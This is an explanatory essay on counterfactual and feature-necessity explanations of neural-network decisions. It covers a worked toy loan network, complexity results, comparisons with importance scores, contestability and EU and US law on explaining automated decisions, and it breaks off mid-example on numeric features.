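# Counterfactual and feature-necessity explanations of neural network decisions: what they answer, what they cost, and when users can be given them

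## What counterfactual and necessity questions ask of a model

Counterfactual and feature-necessity explanations both account for a single decision by a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a neural network's output. She may ask a counterfactual question about what would have had to differ for the bank to approve her. The answer is a change, such as more savings or a cleaner payment record. She may also pick one fact she suspects, such as her postcode, and ask whether it decided the case. This is a necessity question, which has a yes-or-no answer.

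Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of answer by their wording. An answer that begins "if it were the case that" names something missing from the application that would have changed the decision. For example, if Alice had earned $35,000 instead of $20,000, she would have qualified. The necessity form begins "if it were not the case that" and names something in the application without which the decision would have been different. They think this form suits people better because it is short and covers every alternative value at once, but they also prove that some decisions have no such answer.

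Both questions make sense for a neural network because a trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a number, whether the applicant is real or invented. The bank can enter an application again with only the payment history changed and see what comes out, although nobody can rerun the past year with a different payment history. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give this as the reason the causes of a computer system's decisions are easier to establish than causes in nature. Each such run is a model evaluation, and the computation needed for an explanation depends largely on how many evaluations it takes.

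### A loan network small enough to check by hand

A feature is one input the model receives about a case, and an instance is a complete case, with a value for every feature. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) restricts features to yes and no, written 1 and 0, so a model is a function that takes a row of these values and returns a single yes or no. A query is a precise question about a model and an instance, with a definite answer. The loan network below follows this set-up, with five features and two applicants as instances.

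| Feature | Meaning | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable job | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | clean payment record | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | savings | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | postcode group | 0 | 0 |

The rule is to approve an applicant who has a stable job (1) and either a clean payment record (2) or both savings (3) and a guarantor (4). This can be written as 1 AND (2 OR (3 AND 4)). The postcode group does not affect the decision.

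A ReLU network can carry out this rule. Its hidden units (the ones between input and output) each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is to say relu(z) = max(0, z). Three hidden units are enough, with x1 to x5 standing for the feature values:

- c = relu(x3 + x4 − 1)
- p = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
- q = relu(x1 + c − 1)
- approve if p + q − 1 ≥ 0

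Each hidden unit works as an AND, since the sum of two yes/no values minus 1 is positive only when both are 1. The last line works as an OR. In practice, networks usually output a smooth score between 0 and 1. But Barceló and colleagues observe that the yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a threshold the final sum falls, so a hard cut at zero can give the same decision.

For applicant A, c = relu(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, p = relu(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and q = relu(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The final sum is −1, so the network outputs a refusal. For applicant B, c = relu(0 + 0 − 1) = 0, because the unit replaces the −1 with 0. The same happens for p and q, and the final sum is again −1.

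The two applicants get the same decision and the same final number, but A needs only one change to be approved, while B needs at least two. If A had a clean payment record, p would become 1, the sum would become 0, and the output would be an approval. If A had savings instead, c would become 1, then q would too, and the sum would again be 0. For B, getting a job without a clean record leaves p and q at 0, as does getting a clean record without a job. B needs either a job and a clean record, or a job, savings and a guarantor.

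If A asks "was it my payment record?", the answer is yes, in the sense that changing this feature alone would change the decision, which is the test for whether a feature is necessary. If B asks "was it that I have no job?", the answer is no, because B would have been refused even with a job, although B also can't get the loan without one.

### The definition of a counterfactual explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the term "counterfactual explanation" into the debate on automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables and the model's output, then states what the output would have been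 if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any decision. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal one changes the values as little as possible, an idea they take from the philosophical concept of the "closest possible world" in which something is different.

Written as a problem for a computer, with x for the instance, x′ for its changed version, f for the model and y′ for the wanted decision, the definition reads:

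minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

This is the form that Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, treat as the classic one (XAI is short for explainable AI). The equation that Wachter and colleagues actually solved folds the condition into the quantity they minimise:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the two versions and λ sets the penalty for missing the wanted output. They minimise over x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. In the loan network the natural distance is the number of features that change, so the minimum is one for A and two for B.

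With richer features, the choice of distance measure matters more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate average and admission-test score, then looked for the smallest change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. One student had an undergraduate average of 3.1, a test score of 39.0 and a prediction slightly above the mean. When they measured distance as the plain squared difference, the closest counterfactual cut the undergraduate average to 1.5 and barely changed the test score, to 38.4. When they summed absolute differences and scaled each feature by its typical spread in the data, the undergraduate average stayed at 3.1 and the test score fell to 34.0. "The smallest change" therefore means little until someone specifies how to measure it. Artelt and colleagues warn that the right measure depends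 heavily on the use, even though many software packages fall back on a default.

An explanation can also be defined without a cost function. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of features that alters the decision when all of them change to chosen replacement values, while no smaller part of the set does so. Such a set is a contrastive set. For B, job and record form one, and job, savings and guarantor form another. In either set, leaving any one feature unchanged brings back the refusal. Only the set of job and record is a minimum change.

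A counterfactual does not show whether the features it leaves unchanged were necessary to the decision. If A is told that a clean payment record would have brought approval, A does not learn that a change in savings would have brought it too. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race. A closest counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Anyone who suspects that a particular feature mattered has to test that feature.

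### How importance scores differ

The most common explanations of model outputs instead give each feature a number for its share in the result. The best-known tool, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory. The method reveals an instance's features one at a time, measures how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages the change from each feature over all possible orders.

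Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal. She still doesn't know whether changing one of them would reverse the decision, whether she must change both, or whether even that would fail. They also compare two decision rules with three binary features, all set to 1. The first rule outputs yes if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, the second only if both are. The Shapley values for this decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 under both rules, but reversing it requires changing both features under the first rule and only one of them under the second.

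The loan network behaves in the same way. If we code approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and let each unrevealed feature be yes or no with equal probability, B's missing job gets the largest negative score, −0.15, followed by the payment record at −0.11, then savings and the guarantor at −0.03 each. For A, the payment record has the largest negative score, −0.32, followed by savings at −0.23, while the job and the guarantor get positive scores. Changing the top-ranked feature reverses the decision for A but not for B, and the scores don't show this difference.

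*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a harsher case. In a small decision tree with three features, only feature 1 can alter the output for the instance they study, yet its exact SHAP score is 0. Features 2 and 3, which can't alter the output, score 0.08 and −0.5. They built the tree to show that this failure can happen, and how often it does is less clear. They also compared SHAP's rankings on 11 datasets with those of their own logic-based variant, on a scale where 1 means the same leading features in the same order. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a simple flower dataset to zero on images of handwritten digits. They read this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the simpler data. *GradCFA* (2026), which derives importance scores from counterfactuals, picked the same top feature as SHAP on all three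 datasets where it reports a comparison (credit approval, obesity and fetal health). A high score is therefore a reasonable hint about which features to test, but it can't replace running the model on the changed instance.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that the usual counterfactual methods list the features that change but don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Scores do provide this information.

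### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Everything so far concerns what the network does with its inputs. The network approves a version of A with savings, but it doesn't follow that savings make A more likely to repay. Wachter and colleagues explain that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker's belief depends on, and that the belief may be false. Their example is somebody who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A different birthday would have changed this believer's verdict, even if star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness.

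There is a second gap between changing an input to the network and changing a person's circumstances, because the definition holds all other features constant. If B finds a stable job, B's savings may well grow within a year or two, and a guarantor may be easier to find, so the real consequences of the job could differ from the change in the network's output when x1 alone goes from 0 to 1. Wachter and colleagues admit that treating features as independent is naive, but defend it on two grounds. The assumption is reasonable for a person checking her file for errors, because entries may be wrong one by one. An accurate causal model of how such features affect one another is also very hard to build, let alone to explain to a customer. Artelt and colleagues mention separate research that builds causal models into counterfactuals, but add that such models are often unknown in practice, and that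 existing work on the computational difficulty of counterfactuals covers only the non-causal kind.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about the network alone or the whole decision process. A network may predict the chance of default while the bank decides on expected profit. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, the bank may then lend to a fairly risky customer if the interest rate is high enough. A change that lowers the predicted risk may therefore leave the decision the same, and a higher interest rate might change the decision without changing the prediction. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs an explanation of the whole process, including its thresholds. In the loan network, the output is itself the decision, so the distinction doesn't arise.

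### Complexity classes, and what hardness implies

With five yes/no features there are 32 possible applicants, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Each further feature doubles the number. With 30 features there are about a billion, which would take about twelve days to try at a thousand model evaluations a second. With 60 features it would take tens of millions of years. Complexity theory studies whether a problem can be solved by a faster method, one whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the input, such as with its square or cube. For explanation queries, the input includes the network.

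The class P consists of yes/no problems that can be solved quickly, meaning in polynomial time. "Does the network approve A once the payment record is clean?" is in P because evaluating the network once answers it.

NP is the class of problems where a yes answer can be checked quickly. One example is whether B can get an approval with at most two changes. Finding the changes may take a long search, but once someone has found them, a single evaluation of the changed application confirms that they work. There is no known way to check a no answer as quickly.

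For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. One such problem is whether A's lack of a clean payment record guarantees refusal, whatever the other features are. The answer is no, because the model approves an application with a job, savings and a guarantor but no clean payment record. Had the answer been yes, proving it might have required checking every combination of the other features.

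The class Σ2p is one level higher. An example is the question of whether A has two features whose present values guarantee refusal, whatever the values of the rest. The missing record and the missing savings are such a pair. But even when the right pair is known, checking it is a coNP problem, because one has to show that no combination of the other features leads to approval.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nearly all researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k features can change a ReLU network's decision, which is the yes-or-no version of finding the minimum change.

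This worst-case result rules out any single procedure that is fast for every network and every applicant. A given bank's network may still be easy, as the loan network plainly is. The hardness proof also doesn't establish whether typical trained networks have regularities that a solver can exploit. Even a problem in P can be expensive to solve, since the polynomial can be large and each evaluation of a big model costs money.

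Hardness also depends on the exact query, and a small change of wording can remove it. Wachter and colleagues wrote that standard techniques compute counterfactuals efficiently even for the largest networks of their day. This is consistent with the proof because they used gradient search (following the slope of the output towards the wanted decision), which looks for a good change without proving that it is the smallest. Artelt and colleagues write that most existing methods likewise return a change that works but can't guarantee that it is the best. If such a search returns a job, savings and a guarantor as the changes B needs, one model evaluation will confirm that they bring approval, but B will not learn that a job and a clean payment record would have been enough.

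## Why people ask: acting, contesting and checking a decision

How much B loses by hearing only of the larger change depends on why B asked. If B plans to apply again, B could waste effort saving up and finding a guarantor. If B thinks the bank has the wrong employment details on file, B needs to know whether the correct details would have led to approval, and advice about guarantors doesn't answer that. A regulator who suspects the bank of treating applicants from some postcodes worse than others has a different question, which may not concern B at all.

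### The query that fits each purpose

Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. It requires a counterfactual whose changes the person can make. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of software that filters job applications. A rejected applicant can act on learning that one more internship would have led to an interview, but not on learning that being three years younger would have. A small change is useful here because each extra step takes time or money, although the change with the fewest features isn't always the easiest to carry out.

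Someone contesting a past decision needs to know whether a wrong or improper fact decided it. Suppose the bank has confused A's payment record with somebody else's. If running the network with the correct record gives an approval, A can show that the mistake was decisive. If the bank has overlooked B's job, the same test still gives a refusal, so that mistake made no difference. If the bank has both B's job and payment record wrong, only correcting both gives an approval. It therefore makes sense to correct all disputed entries together, which also takes a single model evaluation. No search for the smallest change is needed, because the person supplies the values to try.

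An auditor asks whether a sensitive feature plays any part in the decisions, and the one-feature test can mislead on this question. B's missing job is not a necessary feature, but it counts against B because the network refuses anyone without a job. A set of features is sufficient if their present values fix the decision whatever the other features are, so the missing job is a sufficient set on its own. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The job is therefore relevant to B's refusal without being necessary to it.

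To show that the postcode doesn't affect the decision for any possible applicant, the auditor has to compare pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. The loan network has 16 such pairs, and both applicants in each pair get the same decision. A single pair with different decisions would prove that the postcode matters, but proving that it doesn't requires accounting for every pair. This is much harder in a larger network. With 30 yes/no features, there are over 500 million pairs, and the auditor must either check them all or find an argument that covers them together.

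These queries only work on facts that the model receives as inputs. A lender that doesn't record race can't rerun an application with a different race, but its network may still disadvantage a racial group through features that correlate with race. Huang and Grote give the well-known example of ZIP codes in heavily segregated areas. To detect this, an auditor needs data on race from outside the model, which privacy law makes hard to collect. The EU clarified the legal position in July 2026 with a new Article 4a of its AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies that supply high-risk AI systems may process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that no other data will do and that they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Organisations that use such systems may do the same, but the article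 doesn't require them to.

### Why a true counterfactual may be no help in a dispute

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that an institution revoke its decision. They count a demand for review, correction or a rerun as a demand to revoke. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong. For simplicity, they assume that the decision is fully automated. If an official makes the final decision, the applicant would also have to find out whether the official corrected a bad output or made poor use of a good one.

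Their main argument is that one counterfactual can't be expected both to help people improve their chances and to give them grounds for a complaint. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and an institution that chooses one to help people improve their chances will pick features they can change. Grounds for a complaint tend to lie in features they can't change, such as race, gender or age. The institution and the person also have different interests in a dispute, and the institution may prefer to give out only harmless counterfactuals, a practice that the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

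Huang and Grote imagine a man called Kenji whom a hiring model rejects. The software reports that the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he had been white, but the software's distance measure counts that as a larger change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because the measure is questionable and the employer has no business using race. The argument holds even for someone who accepts the measure, because the decision was wrong to depend on race regardless of the distance between Kenji's file and the altered one.

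Testing one improper feature at a time can miss discrimination. A woman who isn't white may find that changing only her race or only her gender would not have got her an interview, but changing both would have. Race and gender then form a contrastive set, just as B's job and payment record do. If each suspect feature has only one alternative value, two features give three combinations to test, five give 31 and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual takes little computation, but that the computation needed for a set of counterfactuals that could rule out discrimination grows exponentially.

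Even the right counterfactual may need other evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him because of his personality test results. His discrimination claim can succeed only if a better test result would have got him an interview. He also has to show that his condition lowered the result and that it had little to do with how well he would work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, but another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and have no such reports.

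In Huang and Grote's other two cases, the model uses no improper feature. Yaojun is a vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. He is told that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the model can legitimately use diet. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't hold for him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows these facts about diet, iron and his disorder.

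Aisha's bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly and refuses her a mortgage. A counterfactual would expose the error if it named a ratio that she already meets, but that may not be the one she gets. The paper recommends showing her the data on file and letting her correct them. This is generally the better remedy for factual errors, and the rerun described above then shows whether the error mattered.

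For the remaining cases, Huang and Grote propose that people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. Behm could ask about the personality test instead of being told that a doctorate would have got him the job. When the applicant names the change, the institution runs the model once per question and doesn't have to search for a counterfactual. The proposal takes up case workers' time and puts privacy and trade secrets at risk, because enough answers may allow somebody to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Limiting the number of questions reduces that risk but also limits how many combinations of features people can test. Ten questions would not cover the 31 combinations of five suspect features, so the applicant and the case worker would have to guess which ones matter. Huang and Grote leave open how much staff time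 and risk is tolerable.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

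The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

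The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the computation doesn't excuse the organisation from providing an explanation that does.

In the one paragraph of the judgment that deals with counterfactuals, the judges wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Some summaries of the case present this as a duty, but under this wording the national court decides. In its press release the CJEU wrote only that such information "could in particular be appropriate", and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention variations.

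The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used. A single counterfactual might not do that, because it can leave out other features that affected the decision. The judges' phrase about "the extent to which" a variation matters could require more than one example, though they didn't elaborate. The judgment doesn't require the smallest change or a mathematical proof. The words "actually applied" do require accuracy, which mattered in CK's case because the Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false.

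The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions in which a human may make the final choice. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes systems for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness, and Article 86 excludes only the entry on critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental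 rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

This wording does not mention counterfactuals either. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a reasonable reading of the article's purpose, but the text doesn't clearly forbid a bank from describing the role of its credit score and listing the main factors without testing the fact the applicant disputes.

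Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change that date. Its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as shown in *Article 86*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended article.

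The right may be weak in practice until then, and perhaps afterwards. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its system isn't high-risk yet. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems would also exempt a bank's existing credit model from Article 86. Courts will have to decide whether the legislature meant that.

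### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It must give the principal reasons, and can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

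Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system to decide applications can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who barely passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. Both methods produce a ranking of factors, which has the same weakness as importance scores, so a lender can comply with the rule without answering B's practical question.

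The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too opaque for them to identify those reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample list if that item isn't the true reason. Such guidance has no legal force of its own, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons would remain without the circulars because it is in the Act itself.

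Artelt and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of computing explanations could affect whether future laws on explainable AI are feasible. It would if a law required the smallest change that would alter the decision, for any model. The GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B require only a true answer that the person can understand. A bank can check a counterfactual, or test a disputed fact, with one model evaluation, so computational hardness does not justify refusing to explain a decision under the current rules.

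### The hidden-assumptions objection

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan object to both the European and the American style of answer. Both styles mention only a few features, so their usefulness depends on how those features are chosen. They argue that the usual methods rely on assumptions that are easy to overlook and often false.

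Counterfactual methods assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. However, an applicant who raises her income by changing employer also shortens her time in the job, which the model may count against her. The methods also assume that changes in different features can be compared using the data alone. Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its typical spread, but a change that is ordinary in the data may still be very hard for a particular person. Finally, the methods treat features as if they mattered only to this decision, when taking a second job to get a loan could harm someone's health or family life.

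The applicant also has to assume that the model will stay the same until she applies again. Even if the bank tells her that $5,000 more income would have been enough, the network might reject her with $10,000 more, which she would naturally expect to be enough too. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so approval alone may not be the outcome she wants.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that to give advice suited to a person's life, an institution would have to know a great deal about her, so an explanation meant to respect her autonomy ends up intruding on it. They call this the autonomy paradox. They add that the institution gains power over her by deciding which features to mention, and that more useful explanations reveal more of the model.

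Later work answers some of these points. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to look for the least burdensome real-world actions, taking their knock-on effects into account, instead of the altered file closest to the original. This needs a causal model, which institutions seldom have. To address stability, Artelt and colleagues define a version of the counterfactual problem in which the change must work for every plausible later version of the model, but they note that it is still unknown how this requirement affects the problem's computational difficulty.

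Huang and Grote propose their own scheme as an answer to the autonomy paradox. If applicants choose the questions, they can draw on what they know about themselves without telling the institution, and the institution can no longer decide which features they hear about. This is a good answer to both problems, but it makes the leakage problem worse because each extra answer reveals a little more of the model.

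The objection is strongest against recourse. When A asks whether a mistaken payment record caused last month's refusal, A doesn't have to change anything in their life, weigh one feature against another or trust the bank to keep using the same rule. Testing this takes only the correct record and the version of the network that made the decision, so the bank has to keep old versions for as long as people can still complain.

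## Is this feature necessary? The one-feature test

When A disputes the payment record, the bank runs its network once with the record corrected. The formal definition of a necessary feature seems to require much more, because it refers to every possible explanation of the refusal. But *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. The proof is only a few lines long, and it helps explain why a "no" from this test can mislead the person who asked.

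### Sufficient sets and the features in them

Let x be the instance, f the model and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the decision on x if:

f(z) = f(x) for every instance z that agrees with x on all features in S

For A, the missing record and the missing savings form such a set.

A sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains more features, because the condition then has to hold for fewer instances z. So to check whether a sufficient set is minimal, meaning that none of its smaller subsets is sufficient, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. For a set of ten features, that takes ten checks instead of one for each of the 1,023 smaller subsets.

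Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. The loan network, which approves on 1 AND (2 OR (3 AND 4)), gives these results for the two refused applicants:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {2,3} | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
| Necessary features | 2, 3 | none |
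| Relevant features | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Irrelevant features | 1, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Contrastive sets | {2}, {3} | {1,2}, {1,3,4} |

The network uses A's job and guarantor, but they are irrelevant to the refusal because they count in A's favour. The postcode is irrelevant because the network does not use it.

With more features, there can be too many minimal sufficient sets to list. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) consider a model that approves anyone with at least half of n desirable features. With 20 features, an applicant who has all of them has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of ten features.

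A procedure can find a single minimal sufficient set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, but the result depends on the order. If it tries to remove B's job first, it succeeds and eventually returns {2,4}, the missing record and the missing guarantor. If it tries the job last, it returns {1}, the missing job. Both sets correctly explain the refusal, but someone who receives only {2,4} won't learn that the missing job was enough by itself.

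### Why changing one feature is enough

The theorem states that a feature t, named by the user, is necessary exactly when changing t alone can change the decision.

Suppose that fixing every feature except t fixes the decision. Those features then form a sufficient set. Removing features from it one at a time eventually produces a minimal sufficient set, which can't contain t, so t is not necessary.

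Conversely, suppose that t is not necessary. Then some minimal sufficient set does not contain t. Adding every other feature except t keeps the set sufficient, so fixing all features except t guarantees the decision.

Feature t is therefore necessary if and only if some other value of t changes the decision while everything else stays the same. For the model with 20 desirable features, 20 model evaluations are enough to test every feature of the applicant who has them all. None is necessary, because an applicant who loses one still has 19, which is more than ten.

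For yes/no features on ReLU networks, Bassan and colleagues give a test that evaluates the network once with the feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0, then compares the outputs. One of these runs repeats the original decision, so only the other is new. The theorem implies that a feature with D possible values needs at most D−1 extra evaluations, one for each alternative to its present value. The bank can stop as soon as one of them changes the decision. A question about marital status with five categories takes at most four extra runs.

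This test takes little computation compared with checking whether an arbitrary set is sufficient, which is coNP-complete for neural networks. The set in the theorem is easy to check because it leaves only one feature free, so there are only D instances to consider. A larger network makes each run take more computation but doesn't increase the number of runs. The test also doesn't require access to the network's weights, so a bank could run it on a model it rents from a supplier.

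The feature tested has to be the one the user means. Networks often receive a category such as region as a group of yes/no inputs, one for each region. Changing only one of these inputs would create an applicant who lives in two regions or in none, so the bank has to change the group as a whole and count it as one feature.

### Overlapping reasons

B's missing job counts against B but is not necessary for the decision, and the same is true of the other three relevant features. No feature belongs to all three minimal sufficient sets, so if B asked whether each of the five features was necessary, the truthful answer would be "no" every time.

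This matters when a bank answers a complaint. "Your lack of a job did not decide the case" is technically correct, but B would probably take it to mean the job made no difference. "A job alone would not have changed the decision" is as easy to establish and less likely to mislead.

The minimal sufficient sets determine the contrastive sets. Changing the features in a set C can alter the decision exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient. They are sufficient exactly when they include a whole minimal sufficient set, so changing C can alter the decision exactly when C contains at least one feature from every minimal sufficient set. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set, and the contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets.

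To get B approved, the changes must include feature 1, because {1} is a minimal sufficient set. They must also include a feature from {2,3} and one from {2,4}. Changing feature 2 meets both requirements, and without it features 3 and 4 must both change. The contrastive sets are therefore {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The same method recovers the minimal sufficient sets from the contrastive sets, since the minimal hitting sets of {1,2} and {1,3,4} are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Bassan and colleagues credit this duality to earlier work by Ignatiev and others, and report that it has been important for computing exact explanations. The theorem about necessary features is the case in which C contains only one feature.

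The duality also means that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. B can use this to show that the missing job counted. The bank runs the network with only the job changed, with only the record changed, and with both changed. Only the last run gives an approval, so {1,2} is a contrastive set and both features are relevant.

Three runs are enough here because somebody already suspected the right pair. Otherwise, there would be ten pairs to try for B. An applicant with 30 yes/no features would have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Finding the smallest set of features whose change flips the decision is the minimum-change problem.

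### Features with several values

When a feature has more than two values, "necessary" can mean two things. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a model that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. If the day were hot instead, it would pick the beach, but if it were mild, it would still pick the cinema.

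Under Huang and colleagues' definition, the temperature is necessary because one other value changes the decision. Amgoud and Cooper's definition of a local necessary reason requires every other value to change it, so the temperature doesn't qualify. The favourite activity doesn't either, since the model would choose the mountains for a skier but the cinema for a climber. This decision has no local necessary reason, because even changing both features doesn't always change it, as the model also chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day.

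The two definitions agree for a single yes/no feature, which has only one alternative value. Testing either definition takes D−1 evaluations in the worst case. One test stops at the first value that changes the decision, and the other stops at the first value that doesn't.

Neither definition is much use to someone who asks "was it my income?" Under the looser one, the answer is yes whenever some other income would have brought approval, which is likely to be true of most refused applicants. Under the stricter one, the answer is almost always no, since an income one pound lower would probably not have helped. A better question is whether a particular value, such as the income that should have been on file, would have changed the decision.

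Amgoud and Cooper's definition is part of a wider classification. They start from nine axioms, which are properties one might want from a method that produces counterfactuals, and show that the compatible combinations lead to five types of counterfactual. Two types, called necessary reasons, have the form "if it were not the case that". The other three, called sufficient reasons, have the form "if it were the case that". These sufficient reasons change the decision, unlike a sufficient set, which keeps it the same.

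Each form has one global type, which explains a decision category rather than a single case. In the loan network, every approved applicant has a stable job, so having one is a global necessary reason for approval. Refusals have no such reason, because no feature value is common to all refused applicants.

The axioms also make it clear that two requirements one might place on the sufficient form can conflict. The first is that the new values guarantee a different decision for anyone who has them, and the second is that the explanation mention only values the applicant lacks. Both can be met for B, because the network approves everyone with a job and a clean record, but not for A. A clean record changes A's decision but doesn't guarantee approval for people without a job, and the explanation can't mention a job because A already has one. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy both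 requirements and always return an answer.

Nearly all existing methods produce only one of the five types, the one Amgoud and Cooper call local credulous sufficient reasons. An earlier paper had studied global necessary reasons, and Amgoud and Cooper present the other three types as new. The classification shows that a bank using a standard counterfactual tool does not answer whether a named fact was necessary. It doesn't establish which type helps people most.

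### Numeric features

A feature such as income or the length of a loan can take so many values that trying them all may be impractical. Suppose the bank's network also uses the length of the loan in years, t, which can be anything from 0 to 10. For one applicant, with all other features fixed, the score is:

relu(t − 2) − 2·relu(t − 4) − 1

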